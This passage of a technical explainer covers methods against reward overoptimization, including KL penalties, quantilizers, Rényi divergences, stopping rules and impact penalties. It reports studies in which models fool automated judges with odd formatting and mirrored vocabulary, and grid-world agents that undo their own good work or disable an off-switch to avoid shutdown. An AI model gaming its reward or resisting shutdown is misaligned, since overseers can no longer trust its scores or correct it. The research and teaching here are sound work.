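They also bound the method's regret under the true reward, with a bound that has three parts. The first comes from having too few samples and shrinks as N grows. The second comes from softening the selection and shrinks as β falls. The third comes from errors in the proxy. For ordinary best-of-N, this third part depends on the largest error on any output, however rare, while for soft best-of-N it depends on an average that gives large errors extra weight.

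Ordinary best-of-N has the better bound when the proxy is perfect, but some positive β can give soft best-of-N the better bound when the proxy is imperfect. These bounds are upper limits, so a better one doesn't prove that soft best-of-N performs better in any given case. All the bounds get worse when the reference policy rarely produces the best outputs, which is the weak-reference problem again.

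In their main experiment, a small language model (Olmo-2 1B) answered prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. A reward model selected one of up to 256 answers, and another language model scored its harmlessness from 0 to 1. Using a better reward model helped far more than softening the selection with a bad one. With a strong reward model, more samples raised harmlessness from about 0.5 to above 0.8. With a weak one, ordinary best-of-N got worse at large N and softening reduced the decline, but harmlessness stayed between roughly 0.48 and 0.52.

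The decline at large N is overoptimization, and it also occurs outside text. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that control robots and found that as N grows, selection increasingly favours actions whose predicted scores are too high. A decline isn't inevitable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four possible patterns as optimization gets stronger: the true reward can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start.

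### When the error has a heavy tail

In the table above, a KL penalty failed at a fixed β because the error was large. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that it can fail however large β is. They write the proxy score as the true score plus an error, and ask how often extreme errors occur under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. City sizes and share returns are roughly heavy-tailed, while a bell curve is light-tailed.

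If the proxy score is heavy-tailed, some policy has an average proxy score as high as we like and a KL divergence as close to zero as we like. The policy copies the reference policy nearly all the time, and on rare occasions produces an output with an enormous score. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³ under the reference policy, and the new policy raises it to 1/√t:

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding it, reference policy | Chance, new policy | Gain in average proxy score | KL divergence |
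|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 1 in 100 | 150 | 0.22 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻²⁴ | 1 in 10,000 | 15,000 | 0.0045 |
| 10¹² | 10⁻³⁶ | 1 in a million | 1.5 million | 0.00007 |

In the last row, extreme outputs are 10³⁰ times as likely as before. The KL divergence stays small because it multiplies the logarithm of that ratio, about 69, by the new probability of one in a million. If the extreme scores are pure error, unrelated to quality, the average true score doesn't change.

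A KL penalty of any strength therefore leaves the objective without a maximum, since there is always a policy with a higher proxy score and a smaller penalty. In the formula for π\*, the sum Z is infinite. The regularized problem is still ill-posed because it fails Hadamard's first condition, that a solution exists, though Kwa and colleagues don't put it in those terms. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would have raised the chance in the first row from 10⁻¹² to at most 10⁻¹⁰.

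Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the average true score without limit if the true score and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true score has no upper limit. This is because exp((V + X)/β), for a true score V and an error X, is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), so the error doesn't interfere with selecting for the true score. If V and X are also normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in the true score.

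Independence is a strong assumption, but without it, a light-tailed error that averages zero is not enough. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy equals the true score except for middling outputs, those with a true score between −1 and 1, where it has a light-tailed error that averages zero. A proxy score above 6 is then over a million times more likely to come from a middling output with a large positive error than from an output that is really that good. As we optimize the proxy harder, the true score settles at a middling level.

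Replacing the KL penalty with a quantilizer does not ensure a good result either. Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that picks at random among all outputs that score above a threshold. This amounts to a quantilizer whose q is the reference policy's chance of passing the threshold. Under slightly stronger conditions, they prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, raising the threshold brings the true score back down to the reference average.

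Suppose 10% of outputs are good and score 1, the rest score 0, and a glitch adds 100 points to one output in a thousand, regardless of quality. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 returns a good output about 99% of the time. With q = 0.001 it returns only outputs with the glitch, and 10% of those are good. The limit on density ratios still holds, so hidden harm stays bounded, but the quantilizer is no better than sampling from the original outputs.

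### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly bell-shaped, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama, for a gain of less than 0.03 in average reward. This search method therefore did not find the low-divergence exploit that the theorem describes. A model with a limited context can produce only finitely many texts, so its rewards can't be strictly heavy-tailed, but they can behave that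 way over the range that matters.

These results are puzzling because earlier experiments found overoptimization with reward models of this kind. Kwa and colleagues think the likely cause is that errors depend on quality, as in the example with middling outputs. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has. Better search might also find worse errors. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) describes how an automated judge can agree with the true reward on typical outputs but overrate a few rare ones. In its tests on clinical notes and on flattery, correcting the judge with expert labels on the model's own outputs did not stop the model from exploiting it, but labels on examples chosen to expose such errors reduced the problem.

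### Penalizing large ratios more heavily

Since the trouble comes from huge density ratios, we can penalize them more heavily. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order α, which averages the density ratio raised to the power α:

D(π‖π₀) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ π₀(a)·[π(a)/π₀(a)]^α

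As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. In the three rows of the heavy-tail table, the divergence of order 2 rises from about 18 to 37 to 55 as the exploit gets more extreme, while the KL divergence falls towards zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on the divergence also limits the gain in proxy reward, provided the chance of the proxy reward exceeding x eventually falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ. The power law in the table falls more slowly, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a similar limit for order 2 whenever the reward has finite variance.

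Unless the limit is very loose, the best policy has the form

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · (r(a) − t)^(1/(α−1))

for actions that score above some threshold t, and zero for the rest. With α = 2, an action's weight grows in a straight line above the threshold, instead of exponentially as it does under a KL penalty. As α increases, the exponent shrinks towards zero and all actions above the threshold get the same extra weight, which makes the policy a quantilizer. This fits the definition, because in the limit the divergence becomes the logarithm of the largest density ratio. The KL penalty and the quantilizer are therefore the two ends of one family of regularizers, which differ in how severely they treat a rare action that becomes much more common.

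Zhang and colleagues tested the family on a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They deliberately made the rewards heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of up to 10 while preserving their ranking and sign. A larger reward model, not used in training, stood in for the true reward. This model's scores rose and then collapsed during training under the KL penalty, but generally rose and levelled off for orders from 2 to 10. The same pattern appeared when they trained a model to find meaningless token sequences that a reward model overrates.

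All the runs used a penalty weight of 1, which favours the higher orders in this comparison. The Rényi divergence never decreases as its order α rises, so the same weight gives a stronger penalty at higher orders. Some of the added stability may therefore come from stronger regularization rather than from the order itself. Separating the two effects would require runs matched for overall penalty strength.

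## How strong the penalty must be

Each method in the previous section has a setting that somebody must choose, such as the weight β of a KL penalty or the fraction q of a quantilizer. Somebody must also choose Tikhonov's weight α. If the penalty is too weak, errors in the data dominate the answer, and if it is too strong, the data hardly matter. In inverse problems the right strength depends on the size of the errors, which in general can't be determined from the data alone.

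### Fitting the data no better than the truth does

The standard rule is Morozov's discrepancy principle, which Benning and Burger describe as comparing the misfit with the noise level. Even the true cause misses noisy readings by the amount of the noise, so an answer that fits much better must be fitting the noise. The solver should therefore lower α only until the misfit falls to the noise level.

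In the two-reading example, the readings were (2, 2.002). If the error is about 0.001, the principle gives α ≈ 0.001 and an answer within a thousandth of (1, 1). With the same readings and method but an error of only 0.00001, α drops to about four billionths and the answer becomes (0.01, 1.99).

In 1985 Bakushinskii proved that even a cleverer rule can't, in general, work out the error level from the readings, a result now known as the Bakushinskii veto. *Regularization of statistical inverse problems and the Bakushinskii veto* (2010) gives a short proof. Suppose some rule uses only the readings, and its answer always approaches the true cause as the error shrinks to zero. Given error-free readings y, it must return their exact cause. Now take error-free readings of other causes that lie closer and closer to y. The rule must return the exact causes of these too. But they could also be readings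 of y's cause with smaller and smaller errors, so the rule's answers must approach y's cause. The cause would then change continuously with the readings, so the problem was stable to begin with.

The veto concerns the worst case. Clason points out that it doesn't rule out such rules for problems with finitely many unknowns, though a rule that works there has to depend on the number of unknowns. Rules that ignore the error level often work in practice because they use the misfit to estimate the noise reasonably well. Mathematicians still call them heuristic, and *Noise level free regularisation of general linear inverse problems* (2022) gives the veto as the reason.

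Repeated measurement is one way around the veto. In *Beyond the Bakushinskii veto*, Harrach, Jahn and Potthast (2018) average n readings and estimate the error of the average as the readings' standard deviation divided by √n. They prove that, as n grows, the answer given by the discrepancy principle approaches the true cause with a probability that tends to 1, whatever the distribution of the errors. On rare occasions the estimated error is far too low, and the answer can be so wrong that the average squared error doesn't converge. They therefore also consider a minimum value for α that applies whatever the data.

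The proof assumes that the readings are independent and correct on average. A kitchen scale that always reads 100 grams heavy breaks the second assumption, and repeated weighing will never reveal the error because the readings are consistent with each other.

Deciding when to stop an iterative solver requires knowing the noise level in the data. In a test from *A multi-level preconditioned Krylov method* (2013), three solvers reconstructed the same 160-by-160-pixel picture from simulated scanner data with 1% noise. Their answers were closest to the true picture after 3,000, 100 and 14 iterations, and then got worse. A fixed number of iterations is therefore a poor stopping rule. *Computational methods for large-scale inverse problems* (2021) describes the usual rule, which is to stop when the misfit reaches the noise level.

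### Penalties and worst cases

When a system chooses behaviour, the proxy objective serves as the data, and the error is the gap between the proxy and the true objective. The penalty's strength should therefore depend on how wrong the proxy may be. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) makes this connection exact by showing that maximizing a penalized reward is the same as maximizing the worst-case reward under an imaginary adversary who can alter the reward within certain limits.

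For a single decision with a KL penalty, the limits are easy to derive. Let Δ(a) be the amount by which the proxy overrates action a, and suppose that the errors satisfy

Σ π₀(a) · exp(Δ(a)/β) ≤ 1

Such errors can lower the average score of a policy π by at most β · KL(π‖π₀). The errors Δ(a) = β · log[π(a)/π₀(a)] lower it by exactly this amount, and they meet the condition because the sum is then the total probability under π, which is 1. Jensen's inequality shows that no other permitted errors lower it more. A system that maximizes its average proxy score minus β · KL(π‖π₀) therefore chooses the policy with the best worst-case true score.

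So choosing β amounts to claiming that the proxy score of any single action a is too high by at most β · log(1/π₀(a)). With β = 1, this limit is 0.36 points for an action that people take 70% of the time and 13.8 points for one that they take once in a million times. The limit rises by 2.3 points for an action that is ten times rarer.

This explains why the KL penalty in the folder example worked when the proxy scored deletion at 10 but failed when the score was 30. Suppose deleting everything is really worth 0 and the proxy scores the other actions correctly. The sum in the condition is then 1.02 for a score of 10, barely over the limit, and about ten million for a score of 30. Exceeding the limit weakens the guarantee by β times the logarithm of the sum, which is 0.02 points in the first case and 16 in the second.

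Given the equivalence, choosing a penalty means judging which errors the proxy is likely to have. Almost any reasonable penalty corresponds to some set of possible errors, so the equivalence doesn't show that a KL penalty is the right one.

### Correlated proxies

A more natural measure of a proxy's quality is how well it tracks the true reward in ordinary use. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a proxy r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. For example, average speed is a correlated proxy for commuting time because, in ordinary traffic, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy in a way that leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy gets. Their remedy, ORPO, penalizes departures from the reference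 policy.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead look for the policy that does best under the worst true reward with the given correlation. Their bound follows from splitting the true reward into two parts. Rescale both rewards so that, under the reference policy, they average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. The true reward is then r times the proxy, plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. If a new policy raises the average proxy score by c, the first part contributes r · c. The second part depends on the unknown remainder, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much harm it can do:

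gain in true reward ≥ r · c − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − c²)

Here χ² is the average of (density ratio − 1)² under the reference policy. In tasks with many steps, the density ratio compares how often the two policies reach a situation and take a given action there. Dividing the bound by r gives the proxy gain minus a penalty with weight √(1 − r²)/r. The weight is about 0.48 when the correlation r is 0.9, 1.73 when it is 0.5, and 9.95 when it is 0.1.

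The penalty's weight closely resembles Tikhonov's α, although Liu and colleagues don't make the comparison. Under Gaussian assumptions, α is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the prior. The corresponding ratio here is (1 − r²)/r², the variance in the true reward that the proxy misses divided by the variance it captures. The weight is the square root of this ratio because the penalty is itself a square root.

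We can apply the bound to a quantilizer whose proxy scores follow a bell curve under the reference policy. All gains are in standard deviations:

| Fraction q | Gain in proxy | Guaranteed gain in true reward if r = 0.9 | If r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.46 | −0.12 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 0.64 | −0.54 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.52 | −1.23 |
| 1% | 2.67 | −1.78 | −6.97 |

With a correlation of 0.9, the guaranteed gain is largest at around q = 20% and disappears well before q falls to 1%. This guarantee is pessimistic, since if the remainder were unrelated to which actions the quantilizer selects, the true gain at q = 1% would be 0.9 × 2.67 = 2.40.

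### Five environments

Liu and colleagues compared their max–min method with ORPO on controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin, watering tomatoes in a grid world, and fine-tuning a language model. They tried several values of r in each environment and chose among them by worst-case performance, without using the true reward. The worst-case columns give scores in standard deviations relative to the reference policy, which scores 0.

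| Environment | r (weight) | True reward: reference | ORPO | Max–min | Worst case: ORPO | Max–min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 (3.18) | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 (1.02) | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Insulin | 0.9 (0.48) | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 (2.29) | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 0.4 (2.29) | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

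The max–min method beat the reference policy on true reward in all five environments, while ORPO fell below it in the pandemic task. ORPO still had the higher true reward in three of the five. The max–min method had better worst-case scores in all five, as expected, since it trains for the worst case. But those scores are all negative, so the bound did not guarantee any improvement over the reference policy. The improvements happened because the actual true rewards were much more favorable than the worst ones the correlation allows.

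The results were very sensitive to r. In the traffic task, only two of the nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 produced a policy better than the reference. Poor results are expected at high values of r, where the penalty is too weak. They are harder to explain at low values, because a strong enough penalty should give back the reference policy. With r = 0.1, the policy in the tomato task scored 0.13, compared with 5.96 for the reference. This looks like a training failure, perhaps in the neural network that estimates the density ratios, and the theory doesn't cover such failures.

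The method also can't limit the harm from actions outside the reference policy's behaviour. The correlation is measured only on that behaviour, so the reward for other actions could be arbitrarily low. The bound excludes policies that take such actions, and the worst-case scores in the table leave those actions out. In the traffic task, ORPO spent about 0.04% of its time on combinations of situation and action that the reference policy had not produced, while the max–min policy spent no detectable time on them. In the tomato task the shares were 0.025% and 0.001%. Liu and colleagues found no such combinations in the pandemic and insulin tasks but suspect that their network can't reliably detect them.

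The gap is serious for the project folder. If the records of ordinary clean-ups contain no case of somebody deleting everything, the proxy could correlate at 0.99 with what the owner wants and still be completely wrong about deleting everything. No finite weight estimated from those records accounts for that error.

### Setting a quantilizer's fraction

We can also set q from a measured error. Suppose the owner scores a random sample of ordinary clean-ups that weren't used to build the proxy, and a statistical bound then puts the proxy's average absolute error at no more than k. In the worst case, all of this error falls on the actions whose probability the new policy has raised by the largest factor, and the policy loses k times its largest density ratio. As with unknown hidden costs, the best policy is a quantilizer, and its worst-case loss is k/q.

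The best q balances this loss against the gain in proxy score. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the best q is about 10% for an average error of 0.05 and about 2.5% for an error of 0.01, so a more accurate proxy justifies harder selection.

The form of the penalty therefore depends on which kind of error we can rule out, and its strength on how much of that error remains:

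| What we know about the proxy on reference behaviour | Penalty that follows |
|---|---|
| Its average error is at most k | k × the largest density ratio |
| Its correlation with the true reward is r | √(1 − r²)/r × √(χ² − c²) |
| The average of exp(error/β) is at most 1 | β × KL divergence |

The third condition is the hardest to check, because a few rare actions with large errors can dominate the average, and a sample may contain none of them. This is a problem in practice because the condition applies to the KL penalty, the penalty developers use most.

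### When to stop optimizing

The best-known overoptimization curves come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They treated a large "gold" reward model as the truth and trained smaller proxies on its judgements, so they could track the true score. With best-of-N sampling, the gold score followed d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty acted much like early stopping. Ali and colleagues had already proved a similar near-equivalence for least squares.

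The overoptimization curve looks just like the semiconvergence of an iterative solver, with the proxy's mistakes in place of the noise. Theorems explain the solver's behaviour on linear problems, but optimizing a proxy doesn't have to make true performance rise and then fall. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a proxy that overrates everything by the same amount. Every score is wrong, but optimizing the proxy never does harm. Wahi also describes a real case in which a revised prompt copied the vocabulary that an automated judge preferred. The judge's pass rate for the model's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the model's precision in identifying defects stayed the same, so the curve had no peak at which to stop.

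A more important difference is that the discrepancy principle has a target, because we know roughly what misfit the true cause would have: the noise level. Nobody knows what proxy score the best policy under the true objective would get, so a rising proxy score doesn't show when to stop. Finding the peak with the formula from Gao and colleagues requires the coefficients a and b, and estimating those requires gold scores.

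*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Karwowski and colleagues, derives a stopping rule that needs only a limit on how far the proxy reward may differ from the true reward. A reward assigns a number to each action in each situation, so we can treat it as a direction in a space with many dimensions. A policy is a point in the same space, given by how often it takes each action in each situation. Its score rises as it moves in the reward's direction. Suppose the true reward's direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's. A step at an angle φ to the proxy is then at most θ + φ away from the true reward's direction, so it can't lower the true score while θ + φ is below 90°. Early in training, the policy can move almost straight along the proxy, so φ is small. Later, φ grows because constraints, such as probabilities that can't fall below zero, force the policy to turn. Training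 should stop when φ reaches 90° − θ.

In their experiments, the rule prevented overoptimization in every case but lost, on average, between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. They had expected some loss, since the rule guards against the worst reward within the angle, but its size surprised them.

A correlation r is also the cosine of an angle, which is about 26 degrees for r = 0.9 and 60 degrees for r = 0.5. The penalty weight √(1 − r²)/r is the tangent of that angle. This angle isn't interchangeable with the other method's angle, because a correlation gives more weight to situations that the reference policy often encounters. But both methods require the same kind of information from the user.

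### Avoiding sharp peaks

Gradient regularization seems not to need an error level. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that a proxy's mistakes often appear as sharp peaks, where a tiny change to an answer greatly changes its score. For example, an automated judge might give a wrong answer top marks because of odd formatting. If the true reward changes smoothly, a sharp peak must be an error. Their method therefore penalizes the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the average reward changes as training adjusts the model's parameters. This steers training towards flat regions, where they expect the proxy to be more accurate.

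They fine-tuned small Qwen 2.5 models and chose the strength of each penalty by a search over several values:

| Task and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, 3B (win rate) | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| School mathematics, automated judge, 1.5B (accuracy) | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| School mathematics, automated judge, 0.5B (accuracy) | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
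| School mathematics, rule-based check, 0.5B (accuracy) | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

Without a penalty, the models learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented tags. The last row shows that a penalty can also do harm if it is too strong or badly chosen, since the KL penalty made the model worse when the reward was fairly accurate. The length of the gradient may also be a warning sign, because it grew as the 0.5B model began to exploit the judge.

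The method resembles the heuristic rules that the Bakushinskii veto covers. Those rules can work in ordinary cases without a stated error level, but they depend on an assumption about what errors look like. Here the assumption is that the true reward is smooth, much as one might assume that a measured curve is smooth and treat fine ripples as noise. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the correct answer to a mathematics problem may itself be a sharp peak. A proxy could also be wrong across a broad, flat region, and the penalty could then steer the model into that region without the error showing up in the gradient. Ackermann and colleagues didn't observe this, but a proxy that leaves out the owner's raw measurements would be flat in this way, because it gives the same score whether or not they survive.

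Another experiment by Ackermann and colleagues suggests that the results depend on more than the strength of the penalty. Some developers periodically replace the reference policy in the KL penalty with the current policy. After i such resets, the best policy is the same as for a single penalty with weight β/i. (Iterated Tikhonov regularization is a close counterpart for inverse problems. It moves the guess μ to the latest answer and solves again.) But lowering β did not match the results of resetting. A Pythia 1B model that summarized online posts had a win rate of 78.1% with resets and 62.2% with a fixed reference. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the flatter regions that the longer training reaches.

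### Evidence about the proxy's errors

The most direct evidence about the correlation r is a sample of actions whose true reward is known. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r from such a sample and setting the penalty from the lower end of its confidence interval, to be cautious. If 200 labelled actions give an r of 0.7, the 95% interval runs from 0.62 to 0.76, and using 0.62 instead of 0.7 raises the penalty weight from 1.02 to 1.26. With only 20 labelled actions and the same estimate, the interval runs from 0.37 to 0.87, and the weight rises to 2.49.

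We can also use the labels to tune the strength directly. Khalaf and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called HedgeTune. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, tested essentially the same method, along with a more flexible one, on multiple-choice questions about images. They paired a model that was right 63.4% of the time with an artificial proxy whose accuracy they could set, and used 200 questions with known answers to tune the proxy's weight. When the proxy was no better than guessing, at about 40% accuracy, its weight fell to zero. The more flexible method could also use negative weights, which let it benefit from a reliably wrong proxy by choosing against it.

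Disagreement among reward models is easier evidence to gather because it needs no new labels. For *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models' scores for a single answer typically had a standard deviation of about 2 on a scale from 1 to 20. Their comparisons of two answers agreed much more on reasoning questions than on chat. A single penalty weight for all prompts is therefore likely to be too strong for some and too weak for others.

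Banerjee and colleagues prove that, if the errors are Gaussian and the policy changes only slightly, a penalty that weights each change by the uncertainty of the rewards involved is the least likely to leave the policy worse than the reference. In a simulated choice among three actions, accounting for the uncertainty reduced that chance from 39% to 0.15%.

Their proof assumes that the reward models are right on average, as Harrach and colleagues assume repeated readings are. But ten models trained on the same comparisons can share a mistake, as ten weighings on a faulty scale can. If the people who supplied the comparisons never considered raw measurements, all ten models may rate deleting them as harmless. In Liu and colleagues' language-model task, optimizing against a group of reward models improved the true reward only from 15.97 to 16.12, less than either of the other methods did.

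Even a good estimate of a proxy's error can go out of date, because the error depends on which actions the policy takes, and optimization changes those actions. A scanner's noise level doesn't normally depend on which answer the solver is considering, so one estimate serves for the whole calculation. If the owner labels 1,000 ordinary clean-ups and the assistant then chooses from the best 1%, only about ten of the labels concern the kind of clean-up it now performs. The penalties in this section allow for this shift by using the worst case for the unlabelled actions, so their guarantees shrink quickly as the density ratios grow.

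Developers can instead collect new labels from the current policy, though Ackermann and colleagues note that this is costly. New labels don't always help, as the tests on clinical notes and flattery in the previous section showed. A random sample of the policy's behaviour gives a fair estimate of the proxy's current average error, but it may contain none of the rare mistakes that further optimization would make common.

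## Impact penalties as a preference for the smallest change

Quantilizers and KL penalties compare an assistant's behaviour with ordinary behaviour. An impact penalty instead compares the world after the assistant has acted with a baseline, such as the world if the assistant had done nothing. The two approaches can therefore penalize different actions. People overwrite shared files every day, so a KL penalty hardly discourages overwriting one, even when it is the only copy. The same penalty would discourage giving 400 drafts odd new names, because that is unusual, even though anybody can undo it.

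Impact penalties assume that a person who sets a task mostly wants everything else left alone. Nobody can list everything else, so the penalty covers change in general. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) justifies this on the grounds that our surroundings are already fairly good by our own standards, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. This prior suits some tasks better than others, and it would be a poor guide for a robot sent into a burning building, where the surroundings are already bad.

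### The least change that does the job

Several policies leave the owner's project folder with no loose files. If we pick the one that changes least, we have chosen a minimum-norm solution, just as (1, 1) was the smallest pair with sum 2. In practice, designers usually subtract the change from the reward. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write most of the proposals in one form:

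R(s) − λ · d(s, b)

Here R(s) is the proxy reward for state s, b is the baseline state, d measures the change between them, and λ is the weight. The baseline corresponds to the guess μ in Tikhonov's method, d to the squared distance, and λ to α. Lindner and colleagues draw part of this parallel. They call the penalties impact regularizers and suggest treating the penalty as prior knowledge and λ as a control on how far the answer may move from it. They don't mention minimum-norm solutions, but the connection is the same as in Tikhonov's method. As λ shrinks towards zero, the agent picks the plan with the smallest change from the baseline among those with the best proxy score.

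Tikhonov's guarantee of a unique and stable answer doesn't apply to impact penalties in general. It requires a penalty that curves upward in every direction, but an agent often chooses from a list of separate plans. Two plans may change the world by the same amount, and a small error in the reward can still switch the agent from one plan to another.

### A crate in a corner

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues tested impact penalties on small grid games. In one, a crate blocks the agent's way. On the board below, A is the agent, C the crate, G the goal and # a wall. The agent can push the crate by walking into it but can't pull it.

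```
######
# A###
# C  #
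##   #
### G#
######
```

The shortest route takes 5 moves and begins by pushing the crate down into a corner, where it stays for good. In a 7-move route, the agent goes round to the left of the crate and pushes it to the right. If reaching the goal earns 50 points and each move subtracts 1, the agent prefers the shortest route, which scores 45 against 43 for the longer one.

A simple penalty that depends only on whether the agent can return to the starting position fails here, because neither route allows that. After pushing the crate right, the agent can push it back only from the far side, and the agent is then stuck on that side. Both routes incur the full penalty, so the agent still takes the shorter one.

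Relative reachability looks at all the positions the agent could have reached from the baseline, and measures how many of them it has lost:

d(s, b) = (1/N) · Σ max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

The sum runs over all N states x. In the simplest version, reach(s, x) is 1 if the agent can ever get from s to x, and 0 otherwise. (A discounted version gives lower values to states that take longer to reach.)

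This board has 11 free squares, so there are 11 × 10 = 110 ways to place the agent and the crate. From the start, the agent can reach 60 of them. With the crate in the corner, it can reach only 10, because the crate can no longer move. With the crate pushed right, it can still reach 47, but it loses the 3 starting-side positions and the 10 with the crate in the corner. The penalties are therefore 50/110 = 0.45 for the corner and 13/110 = 0.12 for the longer route.

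If this penalty applies once, when the agent pushes the crate, a weight above about 6 makes the longer route worthwhile. Above about 360, the penalty for moving the crate at all exceeds the reward for reaching the goal, and the agent does nothing.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a more general measure, attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer supplies some auxiliary rewards, which stand for other goals the agent might have had. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

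λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the best score the agent could get on auxiliary reward i after taking action a. Suppose there are six auxiliary rewards, one for each square where the crate could end up, including its present one. Doing nothing keeps all six attainable. Pushing the crate right rules out only the corner, for a penalty of λ/6, and pushing it down rules out the other five, for a penalty of 5λ/6.

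The auxiliary rewards don't have to be this informative. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, and five were enough to keep the crate out of the corner. They think this works because an action that spoils one goal tends to spoil many others, including the true one. This makes the approach attractive when nobody can write down the true objective. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* argues that it may be easier to keep an agent able to pursue the right goal than to guarantee that it learns that goal.

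### Choosing a baseline

Using the starting state as the baseline, an obvious choice, makes the agent responsible for changes that others make. In one of the games from 2018, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a customer. Agents with a relative reachability or AUP-style penalty took the sushi off the belt, because once the customer had eaten it, they could no longer reach any state with uneaten sushi. In the project folder, an assistant with this baseline might keep restoring drafts that a colleague had deleted on purpose.

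The inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. But it can lead to offsetting, in which the agent undoes the good it has done. In another game, the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a change at every later step. Under several of the penalties, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. On a scale where 1 is the best behaviour, Krakovna and colleagues scored these agents at 0, compared with 0.98 for an agent with no penalty.

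The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything the agent has already done. The penalty counts each change only once, so the agent gains nothing by reversing it. To catch delayed effects, the method also has to simulate what would follow from acting and from doing nothing.

Turner and colleagues compared these designs in five games. The off-switch game tests whether the agent disables a switch that would otherwise shut it down, and the last game tests whether it stops a pallet on its way to a person.

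| Penalty | Crate | Bumping into a person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, stepwise baseline, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
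| AUP, stepwise baseline, gains and losses | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The off-switch results depend on whether gains count as impact. An agent that avoids shutdown keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it from avoiding shutdown. But penalizing gains also discourages improvements that people would welcome.

The stepwise baseline passes all five games but has a fault that they don't test for. In an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. After that, doing nothing would lead to a broken vase, so the baseline includes the broken vase and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty.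 The paper therefore recommends the ordinary inaction baseline, which gives the agent a reason to close the door.

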